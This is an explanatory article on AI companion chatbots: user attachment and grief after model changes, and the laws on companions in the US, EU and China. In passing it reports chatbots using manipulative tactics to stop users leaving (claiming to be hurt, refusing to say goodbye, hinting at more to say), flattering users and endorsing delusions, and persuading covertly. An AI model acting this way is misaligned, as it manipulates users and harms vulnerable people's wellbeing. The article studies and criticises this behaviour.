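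In another experiment, people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 74 out of 100 when the chatbot refused to let the user go and 70 when it claimed to be hurt, compared with 46 after a neutral farewell. Hints, the tactic that kept people longest, made no detectable difference. A company that wants longer conversations so has a commercial reason to avoid the crudest tactics, but not to avoid hints.

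### When the company changes the chatbot

A user can also lose a chatbot without choosing to leave. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users had grown fond of GPT-4o and found GPT-5 colder.

De Freitas and colleagues compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% among Replika users and from 20% to 33% among ChatGPT users. Many users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among posts expressing this loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

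People who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably more attached to it than most users, and a change in the wording of their posts cannot establish a diagnosis. But the study is more informative than an ordinary survey because the company chose the date, so troubles in users' own lives are unlikely to explain a sudden rise in distress just afterwards.

Complaints about a product can sound like grief. To separate the two, De Freitas and colleagues asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost various things. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that users expected to be about as disappointed at losing their companion as at losing a favourite app, brand or car, but to mourn it more. Only the death of a beloved pet ranked higher for mourning. These were predictions, and users' actual feelings might differ. An earlier version of the research, *Lessons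 From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), found that active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

Users protested the loss of GPT-4o under the hashtag #Keep4o. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied 1,482 posts from the protest in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). About 27% of them showed signs of personal attachment, according to The Decoder, and one user wished for "a chance to say goodbye". But Lai concluded that losing the choice of model was the decisive cause of the protest. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back as an option, then scheduled its final shutdown for 13 February 2026.

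Such reversals may make a loss harder to accept. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that users who thought a change was reversible got stuck repeatedly trying to fix it. Some of the people Moore and colleagues studied performed elaborate rituals and wrote coded messages to carry "their" chatbot into new sessions. Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure, though they may have been less attached or readier to move on.

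*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes an analysis of 30 disruptions to companion apps. Anxiety, stress, grief and language about suicide increased in users' posts immediately after the disruptions.

### Leaving a group, a partner or a chatbot

In practical terms, it is much easier to stop using a chatbot than to leave an abuser or a religious movement in which one lives and works.

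| | Religious movement | Abusive partner | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping contact | May require a new home and job | May require money, housing or police protection | Takes a few seconds |
| Response to leaving | Persuasion by friends in the group | May include pursuit, threats or violence | At most, messages that the user can block |
| Main personal loss | Friends and a shared purpose | Sometimes a home, income or shared friends | A companion and its record of past conversations |
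| Going back | Means facing the group | Means facing the partner | Takes a few seconds, at any hour |
| Ending by the other side | The group can expel a member | The partner can leave | The company can change or withdraw it for everyone |

Most of the Unification Church's London recruits left within two years, and a chatbot has less power than the church to keep people from leaving. A chatbot can do little to pursue those who leave, although some assistants now send unprompted messages.

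Returning, however, takes almost no effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who has given up a companion has a 2% chance of opening the app again on any given day. The chance that they will stay away for 90 days is

0.98⁹⁰ ≈ 0.16,

or about one in six. If deleting the account reduced the daily chance to 0.2%, they would have about an 84% chance of staying away. A former church member who felt a moment of longing at midnight would at least have had to wait until morning, and the feeling might have passed by then.

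Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* describes Abbey, a 45-year-old single mother who considers herself married to a companion on ChatGPT. She has been working with a therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. Brooks used ChatGPT for almost as many hours, but he lost his reason to continue when he learned that the formula was worthless. Abbey already knows that her companion is a chatbot, so a second opinion from Gemini wouldn't give her a similar reason to stop.

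## Limits set by companies and by law

A human partner would have needed to sleep, which would have limited how long Abbey could talk. Lawmakers have begun to impose similar limits by law, and some companies have adopted their own.

### Which chatbots the laws cover

New York's companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025. Section 1700 defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The definition excludes systems primarily designed and marketed for research, technical help or efficiency, so the maker of a general assistant has a good argument that the law does not apply.

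The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines the chatbots it covers by what they can do: give human-like replies, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots. Their inclusion would matter because most of the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial who had sought company from AI had used general-purpose chatbots. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to exempt some of their key products from state rules.

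California and New York both passed stricter laws for under-18s in autumn 2026. California's SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. New York's Article 48 covers almost any chatbot that gives continuing, adaptive replies. Two articles of the European Union's AI Act apply to companion chatbots, though the Act has no special rules for them.

| Law | In force from | Main limits | Maximum penalty |
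|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | No manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | For all users, a notice that the companion is not human, at the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | A notice if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human; for known minors, a break reminder every three hours | Private lawsuits for $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher |
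| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | People must know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| New York, Article 48 | 1 January 2027 | Twelve features banned for under-18s | $25,000 per violation |
| California, SB 1119 | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | For under-18s, time limits, with memory and push notifications off by default | $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one |

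*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts 12 American states with laws on companion chatbots by 1 September. Nine of the laws take effect in 2027. All 12 require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

Article 5 of the AI Act comes closest to a general ban on manipulation by AI. It prohibits subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate clause bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A romance scam would easily qualify, but a plea that keeps a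 user chatting for another minute probably would not, because the harm is too small. The first ban is also hard to apply to flattery that a model picked up in training if nobody chose it as a technique.

### Reminders and time limits

The three-hour reminder restricts availability only slightly, since the user can keep chatting after it appears. Allan Brooks, who talked to ChatGPT for about 14 hours a day, would have received about four reminders a day. The volunteers in Kirk and colleagues' trial talked for 5 to 10 minutes at a time and would never have seen one, yet some became attached to the chatbot.

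China's draft rules set a shorter interval. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave emotional companionship services. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, five agencies published the final measures on 10 April 2026. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) confirms that they took effect on 15 July. The draft indicates what the regulators wanted, but the exact duty now in force may differ.

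OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. During a long session, a pop-up appears with the question of whether this is a good time for a break, and the user can dismiss it with a click.

One objection to reminders to take a break is that most people will ignore them, and research on gambling supports this. In 2015 Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths compared two messages shown after 1,000 consecutive games on an online slot machine. Players stopped in 0.67% of sessions after a plain message, and in 1.39% after one that also told them how few people play for so long and corrected common mistaken beliefs about gambling. The second message was about twice as effective, but players still continued in almost 99% of sessions. Chatbot users might find it easier to stop, since gamblers often want to win back their losses. But people who are lonely or believe they have made a great discovery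 also have reasons to continue.

Obstacles seem to reduce app use more than advice does. In 2023 David Grüning and colleagues studied 280 users of one sec, an app that makes people wait briefly before another app opens and then lets them change their mind. They gave up on 36% of their attempts to open the other app. In a follow-up experiment, the delay and the chance to change their mind both helped, but a message asking people to reflect did not. Although these users had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down, the results suggest that a mandatory notice may be less effective without a pause.

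The content of the reminder is also in dispute. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who supported the three-hour notice, argued in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that an interruption can stop an attachment from forming. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that reminding isolated users that a chatbot isn't human could hurt them by making them feel more alone. These users already know this, they argued, and may have confided in the chatbot for that very reason. A company could test this fairly easily by giving some users reminders about the time and others reminders that also mention that the chatbot isn't human.

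Adam's Law goes further than a reminder by setting time limits for under-18s. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets defaults of one hour per session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place. Two hours a day would have limited Brooks to 42 hours over three weeks instead of 300, but he was an adult, so the limit would not have applied to him. The daily limit applies to each operator's chatbots separately, so a teenager who uses three companies' apps could still chat for six hours a day.

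To apply such limits, companies have to know who is under 18. Eichen and Leong explain that a phone's operating system will pass the user's age bracket to each app. When someone uses a web browser, the company will need another method. The proposed rules allow facial analysis or identity documents, but not the user's own statement of their age. A company can avoid checking ages if it applies the children's protections to everyone.

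Adam's Law repeals SB 243's special rules for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its own time limits and usage reminders do not start until 1 July. California therefore seems to have no mandatory break reminder for anyone during those six months.

The evidence on compulsory time limits is discouraging. In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play from before and after the change and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common. Their data did not separate children from adults, so they may have missed a fall among children. Children may also have avoided the limit by borrowing an adult's account.

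Limits that people choose for themselves have done better. In an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song found that a tool that let people set their own limits reduced the use of social media and other tempting apps by 16%. The volunteers Zhao and colleagues paid to stop using AI for two weeks mostly complied and became slightly less lonely. An adult who wants to use a companion less might benefit from a limit that takes a day to remove, but none of the laws in the table requires companies to offer one.

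A cap could also cut someone off in the middle of a crisis. Adam's Law makes no exception to its time limits for a child in distress, though a parent can relax them. The law does require a crisis protocol, under which an operator that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that operators will have to alert parents, but the law's text allows either measure. A company could reduce the danger by warning users before the hour is up and by connecting distressed users to a crisis line instead of ending the chat.

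### Ending or redirecting long conversations

A long conversation with a chatbot may be less safe for a distressed user than a short one. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that violates the safeguards. This is a reason to limit the length of conversations as well as the hours when a chatbot is available.

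Companies have done so mainly in response to abuse. In the same month, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, largely as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters. Anthropic instructed the models not to use it when someone might be at risk of harming themselves or others. A user whose conversation is ended can start a new one immediately. The feature would not affect a polite, affectionate user who has been chatting for hours.

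For most users, companies instead rely on chatbots to direct them toward other sources of support. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its models should support users' ties to other people and avoid language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

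In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its models. It estimated that an update had led to about 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards on the subject. This measures ChatGPT's replies, so users could remain just as dependent. But Kirk and colleagues' trial gives some reason to expect an effect on users too, since a chatbot's warmth changed how sad participants were to lose it even though sessions were equally short.

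Adam's Law turns several of these principles into duties towards children. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging them from taking breaks, or claiming to have emotions. These rules cover most of the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues observed when users said goodbye, but they apply less clearly to hints that the chatbot has one more thing to say. A regulator would have to argue that such a hint discourages the child from taking a break.

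### Limits on memory

Adam's Law also limits how attentive a chatbot can be by requiring memory between conversations to be off by default. A chatbot may still use earlier information to keep a child safe or apply the child's preferences. Users aged 16 and 17 can return to a stored conversation, as long as the company does not use it to build a lasting profile of them.

New York's rule is stricter and more unusual. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which became Article 48, bars chatbots from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters if they learned it more than 12 hours ago or in any earlier session. Parents cannot switch off this restriction. If the rule were applied strictly, a 16-year-old with diabetes who asks for recipes every week would have to mention the diabetes each time.

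Memory made almost no difference to attachment in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, so the case for limiting memory to prevent dependence is weak so far. Limiting it may do more to prevent delusions. Gemini endorsed Brooks's discovery only when it had seen part of his earlier conversation. A chatbot without memory can give a fresh opinion every day, unless the user pastes in yesterday's conversation. Adam's Law reflects this concern. Before giving a child a chatbot that has memory by default, a company must have controls that stop the memory from weakening the chatbot's safety measures, for example by reviving earlier conversations on risky topics.

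New York also prohibits chatbots from flattering minors, expressing personal opinions to them, or raising their emotions beyond a direct reply to what they wrote. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says that several categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A boy who asks for help with an essay and mentions that his grandmother died yesterday might hope to be asked how he is, but a cautious company could train its chatbot not to ask.

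Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes the Business Council of New York State as warning that the bill would in effect ban minors from increasingly essential tools. This seems exaggerated, since a chatbot can explain algebra without flattery or opinions. But some companies may find it cheaper to exclude teenagers than to work out what the law permits. The attorney general can settle some of these questions by regulation.

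### Disclosure and identity checks

Users who are told that a chatbot is an AI know that nobody is giving up time for them, but Rubin and colleagues found that this knowledge makes replies seem only modestly less empathic. Disclosure also does not reduce the number of people a chatbot can talk to.

Disclosure seems to have even less effect on how persuasive arguments are. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. Each person saw it labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or unlabelled. Most people believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly change how much the message persuaded them. This result is to be expected if people respond mainly to the facts in a message.

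Experiments disagree on whether disclosing the persuader's aim helps more. The disclosure duties in the table cover only whether the user is talking to an AI. The covert assistant that argued about universal basic income would have complied with them, because everyone who used it knew it was an AI. These rules can still be defended on the ground that people have a right to know what they are talking to, whether or not the knowledge changes their minds. Tobey and colleagues note that from 2027 Washington State will also require operators to prevent chatbots from claiming to be human to any user.

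Swindlers will ignore these duties, so limiting how many people they can talk to at once requires someone else to check who is behind an account. In 2024 Steven Adler and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. Each issuer would give a person only one, so a swindler who wanted 1,000 convincing profiles would need 1,000 people's credentials.

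Fraudsters could buy or steal credentials, but this would cost money. If a stolen credential costs $20 and lasts for 100 conversations before a platform blocks it, it adds 20 cents to the cost of each conversation. In the earlier example based on Herley's model, raising the cost from 20 cents to 40 would cut the number of victims from 500 to 250. Scam compounds might get credentials more cheaply from the workers they hold captive. The checks would also do nothing about a network such as the fake dating apps that Anthropic disrupted, because its operators ran the platform themselves.

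### Shorter and slower replies

None of the laws in the table limits throughput. Slowing an AI to human speed removed its advantage over champion debaters, so limiting speed might be the most direct way to weaken AI persuasion within a conversation. It would also make everyone wait a minute and a half for a recipe or a line of code. Limiting the length of replies would inconvenience users less, but shorter replies did not detectably reduce persuasion in the conspiracy experiments.

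A company could choose to slow its chatbot's replies only in conversations about politics or money. It would then have to classify private conversations by subject, and it would slow accurate corrections as much as propaganda. Slow replies would not stop a romance scam, since the AI in Gressel and colleagues' trial won people's trust while replying at roughly human speed.

### Enforcement and voluntary limits

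The largest recent cases rely on older consumer protection laws. On 14 October 2026, eight states separately sued OpenAI. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their allegation that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. OpenAI responded by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for different ages, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, mainly for handling personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages.

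Only the attorney general can enforce New York's Article 47, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. California also lets injured users sue, so enforcement depends less on one office's priorities. Adam's Law also requires independent audits of child safety, with the first due by January 2029 for existing chatbots, but until 2032 it exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption probably covers most companies that specialise in AI companions, while OpenAI, which supported the law, will have to pay for audits.

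Character.AI shows that voluntary limits can be fragile. In autumn 2025 the company limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then in November stopped offering it to them. A year later the company was bankrupt. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that 40 attorneys general warned that the restrictions on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them.

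According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the assets for sale included private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors. On 2 December, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the consumer platform with a bid of over $32 million. The company's chief executive said the new owner was committed to upholding its safety standards.

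From July 2027 the new owner will have to comply with Adam's Law in California if it readmits teenagers. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could bring penalties of up to $50 million, more than the cash reported for the whole platform. Penalties that large could close a small company, but it could pay only what it has. Adults have much less protection. If the new owner makes its characters warmer, lets them remember each user and sets no limit on hours, California's companion laws will still require the suicide protocol and, where users might be misled, a notice that the character is not human.
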